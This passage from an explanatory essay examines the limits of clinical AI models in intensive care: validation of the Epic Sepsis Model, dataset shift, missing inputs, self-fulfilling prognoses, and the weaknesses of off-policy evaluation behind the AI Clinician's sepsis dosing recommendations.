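The researchers found the asthma error because they could read the rule. They knew ways to correct it in the neural networks too, but could not tell what similar errors the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer readable model on 14,199 patients from one of the old datasets. It again gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed.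 The researchers suspected that early or aggressive care explained those two patterns as well, but had not confirmed it.

A low predicted risk is a warning sign when the patient's condition normally prompts extra care. If the kidney model had given the invented patient a risk of 3% despite her septic shock, the figure might reflect the close attention such patients receive, and would then be a poor reason to relax that attention. A hospital can check whether similar patients who received less care fared worse than the model predicted, but there may be few of them, and their doctors may have had good reasons for treating them differently.

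### Alarms that follow the doctor's suspicion

Epic Systems makes electronic patient record software for hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Several times an hour, the model uses a proprietary formula to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alarms in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and the published counts imply that about one alarm in eight was correct. The model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (7%).

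Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little use to doctors.

Doctors often suspect sepsis and order tests or antibiotics before the patient meets the formal definition. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. A high score at that point may well be correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

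Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

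| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of doctors' suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, and alarms that came before doctors suspected anything were correct 5% of the time. Such an alarm therefore left the probability of sepsis almost unchanged.

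The model's use of doctors' actions explains only part of this decline, because early predictions also use less data. The researchers also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The strictest test may also be too strict, because in nearly half of the cases the first sign of suspicion was a lactate test, which doctors also order for other reasons. Even so, the Epic model lost more accuracy than the simple one, and its AUROC of 0.87 came mostly from predictions that doctors no longer needed.

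In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. They tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed suspicion of sepsis. The new version therefore adds something to doctors' own suspicion, which the original did not do in Michigan. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the alarms were correct.

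The study may make the new version look somewhat better than it is. It counted sepsis only in patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it could not include cases that every doctor missed. The alarms were also live, so they could have prompted the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. The study found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. It did not measure whether the alarms helped patients.

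A doctor can compare the time of an alarm with the time of the first order for a blood culture or antibiotic. If the order came first, the alarm may reflect it, and a doctor who took the alarm as independent confirmation would be counting the same suspicion twice. An alarm that came before anyone acted could be more valuable, depending on how often such early alarms are correct. The hospital can find that out only by scoring them separately, as Kamran and colleagues did.

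### Hospitals and patients that change

*Dataset shift* is a difference between the patients or practices a model learned from and those it is used on. Causes include a different mix of illnesses, a new laboratory machine, or a change in when doctors order a test. Pinsky and colleagues warn that even small shifts can substantially change a model's performance.

The original Epic model performed very differently from place to place. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Chance could not explain 99.7% of the variation between the pooled results, although in samples this large even modest differences can produce such a figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range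 of 0.47 to 0.83 across published tests. Some of that spread probably comes from how researchers scored the model, since 0.47 is also the result of Kamran's strictest test.

The 2026 study allows a fairer comparison because it used one scoring method everywhere. All four health systems had first tuned the second version on their own patients, but it still behaved differently in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
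|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms correct at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

With these thresholds, a patient who scored 30 would trigger an alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A doctor who moved between these hospitals could not assume that a score of 30 meant the same thing at each. The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms was correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer.

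Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient comes to hospital than sepsis that begins during the stay. The Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. The study did not report separate results for intensive care, but many ICU patients have complicated illnesses and long stays, so the model's performance in an ICU may be closer to its performance at Michigan than at MetroHealth.

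Shift can also happen within one hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the original Epic model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, but produced very different numbers of alarms for the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the change.

Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluid and drugs, the pressure stays up, and the warnings look like false alarms. If the hospital retrained the model on these patients, the model could learn that the warning signs are harmless.

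Even if the model doesn't explain its recommendations, a doctor may notice that alarms have become much more frequent since the hospital changed a test or a treatment protocol. The doctor may also know that a patient's illness or treatment was rare when the developers collected their data. But the doctor can't calculate a corrected risk from either observation. The hospital has to compare recent predictions with what happened to those patients, and repeat the comparison as its practice changes.

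### Wrong, late and missing information

Even a model that suits the hospital can receive bad information about one patient. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Zero meant that staff had not measured the rate or had assumed it was normal, and the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. A model trained on these records has no basis for telling a rate of 50 from one of 110. If a hospital connected the model to monitors that send every patient's true heart rate, it would receive values unlike any in its training data.

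Caruana and colleagues also found that the predicted risk was lower when the record contained no result for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove. This is probably because doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. A missing result is then a fair sign of low risk, unless the laboratory has lost the sample or staff have been too busy to take one.

The second Epic model has a similar weakness. Its developer advises against using its scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable prediction beforehand. A low score at that stage is no reason to doubt a doctor who suspects sepsis.

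Pinsky and colleagues note that developers usually start with past records, which often differ from live data in quality and availability. An archive may list a laboratory result under the time when a nurse took the sample, although doctors saw the result an hour later. A model tested on the archive would then receive the result sooner than it could on a ward.

The outcome that a model learns to predict can also come later than the point when doctors would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports on 153 clinicians at three medical centres who read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis, which many models use as their target. A model could therefore predict that moment two hours ahead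 and still warn the doctor five hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. However, all the cases were sepsis, and the clinicians might have been slower to treat in a busy unit where most patients did not have it.

Some relevant facts never reach the model, as the Philadelphia study of doctors' and nurses' predictions suggested. For example, the ultrasound finding that the invented patient's heart is poorly filled may be recorded only in the written notes, which a model that uses only numbers would miss.

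Doctors can catch these errors more easily than the other kinds. Someone at the bedside can see that the blood pressure sensor is at the wrong height or that the latest lactate result is six hours old. Finding such an error justifies giving the prediction less weight, and correcting the input may bring the model's figure closer to the doctor's. But a doctor who does not know which inputs the model uses cannot tell how much an error matters. A hospital can measure how often inputs are late or missing by running the model on live data before showing anyone its output.

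### Groups for whom the percentages are wrong

A model can be well calibrated across a hospital but badly calibrated for one group of patients. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of kidney injury and 200 of them develop it, so its calibration looks perfect. If 100 of these patients are in septic shock and 38 of those develop the injury, the risk in that group is nearly twice what the model predicted. The overall figure doesn't show this error because the other 900 patients have a risk of 18%.

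This problem is especially likely for groups with few patients in the data. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk of death fell above the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues doubted that the fall was real, because the data included very few patients over 95. Similarly, Pinsky and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on the records of white patients may perform worse for other ethnic groups.

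Wong, Currey and colleagues checked the second Epic model for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for any group. This is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients. However, they compared AUROCs and typical scores rather than calibration, and did not separate patients by illness, so a doctor treating someone with liver failure or a recent transplant would learn little from the check.

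The doctor can recognise that a patient belongs to an unusual group but cannot know from experience whether the model's figure is too high or too low for that group. Even a hospital may struggle to find out. If the model had predicted a 20% risk of kidney injury for only 20 patients in septic shock in the hospital's records, and eight of them developed it, the observed rate would be 40%. But with so few patients, a true risk of 20% would still be just about compatible with that result. Several hospitals may need to pool their records to settle the question.

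### Predictions that make themselves come true

A forecast of death, whether from a doctor or a model, can help cause the death it predicts. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect severe brain damage and agree with his family to withdraw life support, and he dies. According to the article, this can be a reasonable decision. But if the forecast was wrong, nobody will find out, and the doctors will make the next forecast in the same way.

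Such errors can make a harmful model look more accurate. For example, a model might divide 200 patients, all receiving a treatment, into a high-risk and a low-risk group of 100 each. In the high-risk group 50 die, and in the low-risk group 20 die, which gives the model an AUROC of 0.66. The hospital then decides that treating high-risk patients is futile and stops. Among the next 200 patients, divided the same way, 90 of the untreated high-risk group die, and 20 of the low-risk group die as before. The policy has caused 40 extra deaths, and the AUROC has risen to 0.85.

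*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that this can happen even with a very simple model, and its simulations suggest that the treatment's effect need not be extreme. Retraining can make matters worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe ARDS after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. They therefore do not receive ECMO and die, so the retrained model gives the next such patients a 0% chance.

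Both works rely on theory or invented cases. The clinical evidence comes from doctors' own forecasts, mostly after brain injury. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, reports that doctors often withdrew treatment within days of admission, although they acknowledged that early forecasts were uncertain. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours. The review cites patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation. It also cites a study in which 14.5% of patients with the lowest possible score on a standard coma scale had a good outcome six months later.

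These recoveries prove that some bleak forecasts are wrong, but not how many. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital where doctors combined several tests after cardiac arrest and usually observed patients for at least seven days. They continued to treat some patients despite poor results, yet long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries. This supports slow forecasts based on several tests more strongly than it supports an early forecast or a single figure from a model. The patients whose treatment continued may also have differed from the rest.

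The problem may extend beyond brain injury. *Critically ill metastatic cancer patients returning home after unplanned ICU stay* found that decisions to limit treatment were associated with higher mortality, and could not rule out that doctors' pessimism had contributed to the deaths. If it had, a model trained on such patients would learn the effects of that pessimism along with those of the disease.

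The main warning sign for the doctor is that acting on the prediction would help make it come true. A predicted 90% risk of death is a weak reason to withdraw treatment if many of the patients whose data produced that figure died after doctors withdrew their treatment. The doctor can't tell from the figure how the developers handled such deaths, but can ask them.

Ordinary validation can't expose the problem either. A hospital would need to record when and why doctors limited treatment, and follow the patients whose treatment continued despite a poor forecast. Clinical trials already use some safeguards. In the cardiac arrest trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors must normally wait for a formal assessment, at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial, before withdrawing treatment because they expect a poor outcome. The doctor who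 makes that assessment does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawal. To test a model's own influence, Balcarcel and colleagues propose randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to work with or without it, then comparing patient outcomes.

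## What does a treatment recommendation learned from past records show?

The AI Clinician, the sepsis research system mentioned earlier, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor in four-hour steps. Its developers worked out these doses from the records of patients whose doctors had chosen the treatment. They then used similar records to estimate how patients would have fared on the recommended doses, without trying the doses on patients. The estimate was very favourable, but it depends heavily on a small share of the patients and on assumptions that nobody can check from the records alone.

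### From records to a dose

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) explains that reinforcement learning programs normally learn by trial and error which actions lead to good results later. Trial and error is harmless in the board game Go, but it could harm patients if a program used it to choose drug doses, so a dosing program has to learn from decisions doctors have already made.

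In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues began with 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis at a Boston hospital. They took up to 72 hours of each patient's record, divided it into four-hour steps, and described each step by 48 quantities, including blood pressure, lactate, age and treatment received. A clustering program then grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 *states*. Patients move between states as their condition changes.

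The researchers also sorted fluid doses into five levels, from none to more than 530 millilitres in four hours, and did the same for vasopressors. Each of the 25 combinations is an *action*. The *reward* comes only at the end of the record and is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

The program then estimates the value of each action in each state, written Q(s, a), which is the reward that patients can expect on average after receiving that action in that state. It starts with a guess and corrects it with every step in the records:

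Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the current state and action, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and r is any reward received in between. The learning rate α sets how far one step can move the estimate. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99, makes a later reward count slightly less than an earlier one. Suppose the program values an action at 40, and a patient who received it moves, with no reward in between, to a state where the doctor's next action is worth 60. If α is 0.1, the value rises to 40 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 60 − 40), or about 41.9. After many passes through the records, the reward at the end of each stay influences the values of all the decisions before it.

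This gave the value of what doctors had done. To look for better treatment choices, the researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another and turned the counts into probabilities. The program then picked the highest-valued action in every state, recalculated the values as if doctors would follow those picks from then on, and repeated both steps until the picks stopped changing. The final picks form a *policy*, a table with one recommended action for each state.

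If the AI Clinician were running at the invented patient's bedside, it would place her in one of the 750 states and look up the action for that state in a table. Anyone could read the entry, but it would contain no clinical reason. Advice to stop fluid and raise the vasopressor would be typical, because the model recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than doctors had given. In a second set of records, patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the model would have recommended them 30% of the time.

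### Estimating the effect of doses that nobody gave

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating from past records how patients would have fared under a policy that their doctors did not follow. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. A patient's weight is a product with one factor for each time step:

w = [P(a₁ | s₁) / D(a₁ | s₁)] × [P(a₂ | s₂) / D(a₂ | s₂)] × …

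P is the probability that the policy would choose the action the patient received in that state, and D is the probability that doctors would. In the simplest weighted version, the policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, R:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose 100 similar patients each need a single decision. Doctors give fluid to 80, of whom 60 survive, and a vasopressor to 20, of whom 18 survive. Under a policy that always chooses the vasopressor, the 80 patients given fluid each have a weight of 0 / 0.8, or 0, and the 20 given a vasopressor each have a weight of 1 / 0.2, or 5. The policy's estimated survival rate is therefore (5 × 18) / (5 × 20), or 90%, compared with the 78% who survived under the doctors' decisions. This estimate is fair only if the 20 patients were no healthier than the other 80 before treatment.

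Komorowski and colleagues applied a version of this method to their second set of records, which covered 79,073 admissions to 128 ICUs across the United States. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough formula that links such values to death rates. If a share m of patients die after T time steps, the value is about γᵀ × (100 − 200m). With stays of about 14 steps, the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17% and the AI Clinician's 84.5 to about 1%. Ignoring the discount (γ = 1) gives about 22% and 8%. If either pair of estimates were right, better doses of two ordinary treatments would have prevented more than half of the deaths.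 Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years. A benefit this large is therefore more likely to come from a flaw in the estimate than from better doses.

### How few patients the estimate rests on

Because the factors multiply, a patient counts fully only if the doctor agreed with the policy throughout the stay. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, they will match the policy at every step for about one patient in 32 over five steps, and about one in 8,000 over 13.

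Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured this for a similar policy they had trained on sepsis records from the same Boston hospital. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight in the estimate. Their stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. If 25 patients have equal weight, one more death among them changes the estimated death rate by four percentage points. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

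In one version of the estimate, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors ranked above all the others, including the doctors' own treatment. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched that policy, and they were at lower risk from the start.

The AI Clinician's developers reduced the problem by evaluating a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 99% of the time and takes some other action 1% of the time. Every patient keeps some weight, but often very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a patient whose doctor departed from the advice once gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient whose doctor followed it, assuming doctors were equally likely to choose either action.

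Researchers also have to estimate D, the probability that doctors would choose each action. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that deep neural networks estimated these probabilities poorly in sepsis data, and that a simpler method based on similar past patients did better. Estimating 10% when the true probability is 20% gives a patient's record twice the weight it should have.

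Researchers make so many choices that they can reach very different conclusions from the same records. *Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of the field, describes more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied greatly with the scoring method and how the researchers set up the problem, and random treatment sometimes scored better than a learned policy.

Some researchers now also test a policy on a simulator that has learned from records how patients respond to treatment. *EHR-MPC* (2026) combines this with importance sampling. Researchers can run the policy on simulated patients from start to finish, without having to find real patients whose treatment matched it, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. If the records make fluid look more harmful than it is, the simulated patients will also respond worse to fluid than real patients would.

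### Did patients on matching doses do better?

The AI Clinician's developers also reported that, in the second set of records, the death rate was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the model's recommendations and rose as doses moved further above or below them.

Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so patients on low doses will tend to do well whatever a model recommends for them. Doctors' vasopressor doses matched the model's recommendations 58% of the time. Doctors gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the model recommended none 70% of the time, so the two must have matched on none at least 53% of the time. At least nine in ten matches were therefore cases where the doctor gave no vasopressor and the model recommended none, and such patients tend to be less ill.

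Gottesman and colleagues showed how misleading this kind of comparison can be. They plotted death rates against the gap between the actual dose and the dose their own policy recommended, and found the same pattern. They found it again for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses patients had received, so the patients whose doses were furthest from any policy's recommendation were usually the sickest. Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations is therefore very weak evidence that the recommendations were right.

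### What the records leave out

*Unmeasured confounding* occurs when something missing from the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. The invented patient's heart ultrasound could be an example. Suppose 200 past patients were in her state, half with poorly filled hearts and half with well-filled ones. Their doctors saw the ultrasound scans, but the model's data did not include them. The doctors gave fluid to 80 of the patients with poorly filled hearts and 20 of those with well-filled ones.

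| Invented figures | Given fluid | Not given fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly filled heart | 24 of 80 died (30%) | 8 of 20 died (40%) |
| Well-filled heart | 4 of 20 died (20%) | 16 of 80 died (20%) |
| What the model can see | 28 of 100 died (28%) | 24 of 100 died (24%) |

Fluid helped the patients with poorly filled hearts and made no difference to the others. The model's data include only the bottom row, so it would recommend against fluid for every patient, including this woman.

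Records from more patients would not make up for a missing factor, and Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the records include every important one. Only people who know the disease can judge whether something is missing. Even when a fact is in the records, the model can lose it by grouping patients too coarsely. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, called states, several times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting policies chose the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. A doctor might therefore receive different advice about the same patient for no medical reason.

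The AI Clinician's developers knew that the grouping mattered. They built 500 versions from different selections and groupings of the data, and kept the one with the best result on a cautious measure, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its value. Picking the best of 500 favours versions that scored well by chance, which is one reason they then tested it on records from other hospitals. That test could reveal a chance result, but it could not correct for a confounding factor missing from both sets of records. The developers also kept the recommendations fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour in 500 different ways. The AI Clinician scored clearly higher than the doctors in only 66% of them.

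### The critics and the developers' replies

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in most versions of the model, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. The developers replied that the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, so its value can't be compared with the others. They argued that the AI Clinician did not share this bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That does show that the model had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But the developers also conceded that the method can rank a dangerous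 policy above ordinary care, and a different selection of patients could inflate the estimated value of a policy that gives more vasopressor.

Another dispute was about treatments that doctors rarely choose. Gottesman and colleagues had seen learned policies recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively and many still die, so a rarely tried approach can look better. The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 patient states.

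That safeguard rules out treatments that doctors never use, but it still allows unusual ones. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time. An average state contained about 260 four-hour steps from the training records, so 5% is about 13 decisions. If the invented patient were in one of these states, the advice might depend on what happened to about a dozen people, who each went on to receive different treatment.

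Jeter and colleagues also argued that the model should aim for short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure, as doctors do. The developers replied, more convincingly, that such surrogate measures can improve while survival gets worse, as happened with large ventilator breaths. Rewarding survival avoids this problem but makes learning harder, because the model receives only one result after a dozen or more decisions and it is hard to work out which of them affected it.

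The four-hour steps are another weakness because a patient in shock can deteriorate within minutes. The developers accepted that the steps were coarse and called them a compromise given the available data. They also said the AI Clinician was far from ready for use as a medical device.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, including some of the same team, defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and tested the AI Clinician for them on past records. It made fewer hazardous choices than doctors for three of the hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth. The researchers then retrained it with penalties for such choices. This kind of check can remove advice that doctors already know to be dangerous, but most disagreements, including the one over this woman's bolus, are between two treatments that doctors consider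 acceptable.

### Harmful patterns that score well

When doctors and a family agree to stop life-prolonging treatment, the doctors may lower the vasopressor while the patient's lactate is still rising. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) warn that a model may learn from such records that a patient who is getting worse needs less treatment, which they call *toxic mimicry*.

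Researchers compared two models trained on Boston data. One learned to copy doctors' doses and was given the doses from earlier in the stay. The other was given only the patient's condition and used several methods meant to stop it from copying misleading patterns. On standard tests, the first model matched doctors' doses more closely and had a slightly higher estimated value, at 65.3 compared with 63.4.

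The researchers then raised the lactate value in the patients' records and left everything else unchanged. The second model recommended about 10% more treatment. The first model, which had the better scores, did the opposite of what guidelines recommend. It reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly reversed that reduction at extreme values.

Ren and Liao did not identify the patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. A patient whose lactate rises while nothing else changes is unrealistic. A test that treats guidelines as the right answer would also penalise a model whose recommendations were better than the guidelines. Ren and Liao accept that passing the test does not show that a model helps patients.

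The AI Clinician's developers anticipated part of this problem. They excluded patients who had stopped receiving vasopressors by the time data collection ended and died within the next 24 hours. That rule would miss patients whose doctors limited treatment more gradually, for example by deciding not to raise the dose further.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may later add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the best time to add vasopressin. They trained a model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 US hospitals.

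The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would have done so while patients were receiving a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 when doctors started it). After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the model recommended (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

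This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's. The model chooses only between starting vasopressin and waiting, so there are more patients to compare for each option than with 25 combinations. The data were also hourly, and the estimated benefit is believable. But the advice is far from usual practice. For at least 56% of all patients, the model would have started vasopressin when their doctors never gave it. Doctors who add vasopressin early may also do other things early, such as giving antibiotics, and the analysis can adjust only for what the records contain.

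An earlier randomised trial, *Vasopressin versus Norepinephrine Infusion in Patients with Septic Shock* (Russell, Walley and colleagues, 2008), assigned 778 patients already on vasopressors to receive either vasopressin or more norepinephrine. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The gap was wider among patients with less severe shock (26.5% compared with 35.7%). This fits the idea that vasopressin works best when doctors start it early, but the trial did not test the model's rule.

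### Other hospitals, other years

Dataset shift affects recommendations as well as predictions. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues studied what happens when models trained in intensive care are used in the emergency department. Ren and Liao cite the study as evidence that such models transfer poorly to new settings. A hospital may find this kind of failure harder to notice than a failing alarm, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on the dose not given.

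Changes in medical practice can make good advice out of date. The AI Clinician learned from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. If doctors in those years gave too much fluid, advice to give less fluid and more vasopressor may have been sensible. Doctors who now give less fluid might go too far if they followed the same advice.

### Has anyone tested the AI Clinician on current patients?

In *shadow mode*, a model runs on live data but doctors don't see its output. This can reveal late or missing data, how often the advice differs from the doctors' choices, and whether any of it is plainly dangerous. Timing is a concern for the AI Clinician because its training records included some laboratory results earlier than doctors would have had them. When the developers delayed the slower tests by four hours in the second set of records, the estimated value barely changed. Shadow mode can't show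 whether the recommended doses save lives, because the model doesn't affect which doses patients receive.

In November 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* described a prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician as ongoing. The system's developers do not appear to have published results from that evaluation by October 2026, either from shadow mode or from patients whose doctors saw the advice. The prospective evidence so far is about doctors' behaviour in simulations, where the advice shifted the doses they chose.

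### Compared with a randomised trial

Random assignment balances the groups, on average, even on factors that nobody recorded, such as what a doctor saw on a scan. Off-policy evaluation can balance only the recorded factors that the model includes.

Trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. In the trial of restricted fluid in septic shock described earlier, both groups had almost identical death rates. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023) tested a treatment closer to the AI Clinician's policy, because its restricted group also received vasopressors earlier. In this trial of 1,563 patients, 14.0% of the restricted group and 14.9% of the group given more fluid died within 90 days, before returning home. Chance could easily explain the difference, which was far smaller than the benefit estimated for the AI Clinician.

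The trials do not refute the model, because it recommends less fluid for some patients and more for others. But if a general shift towards less fluid and more vasopressor does little, most of the estimated benefit must come from matching doses to individual patients. This matching is the least reliable part of the advice, since it depends on how a program happened to group patients and sometimes on only a few past decisions.

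Doctors often have no trial to rely on either. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. Gottesman and colleagues argue that ignoring past records would be like telling doctors to learn only from their own patients. They think such models are most useful for finding which of the treatments doctors already give work best, and for suggesting small changes worth investigating.

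The recommendation to give the invented patient no more fluid is therefore evidence that past patients with similar records seemed to do better without it, after an imperfect adjustment for how ill they were. That could justify a trial, and it gives her doctor a reason to check whether she still needs the bolus. It is much weaker evidence that the bolus would harm her, especially if the model has no information about the scan behind the doctor's decision.

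## How far should a conflicting prediction move the doctor's estimate?

A predicted risk is easier to weigh than a recommended dose, because a hospital can check the model's earlier predictions against what happened to those patients. The kidney model gives the invented patient a 40% risk of serious injury, and her doctor estimates 10%. A doctor who treats the model's figure as evidence will usually arrive at an estimate between the two. How close that estimate is to 40% depends mainly on the model's record in past disagreements and on how much of the model's information the doctor has already used.

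### Who is right when they disagree?

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will develop kidney injury. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time (these figures are invented). If their errors are independent, only the model is right for 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% of patients, and only the doctor is right for 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%. They therefore disagree about 29% of patients, and the model is right in 59% of those disagreements (17/29).

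Errors are seldom independent, because the same unusual patients tend to mislead both. If doctor and model are both right for 75% of patients, only the model is right for 10% and only the doctor for 5%. They now disagree about 15% of patients, and the model is right in two-thirds of those cases. In general:

model's share of disagreements = ½ + (model's accuracy − doctor's accuracy) / (2 × rate of disagreement)

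If the model is 85% accurate and the doctor is 80% accurate, they could disagree in anywhere from 5% to 35% of cases. The model would be right in all of the disagreements at the low end of that range and in 57% of them at the high end. A hospital that knows only the two accuracies can't tell how often the model is right when they disagree.

The direction of the disagreement also matters. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 150 patients. For 100 of them, the model predicts injury and the doctor does not, and the model is right about 55. For the other 50, the doctor predicts injury and the model does not, and the model is right about 45. The model is right in 67% of all the disagreements, but in only 55% of those where the doctor expects no injury.

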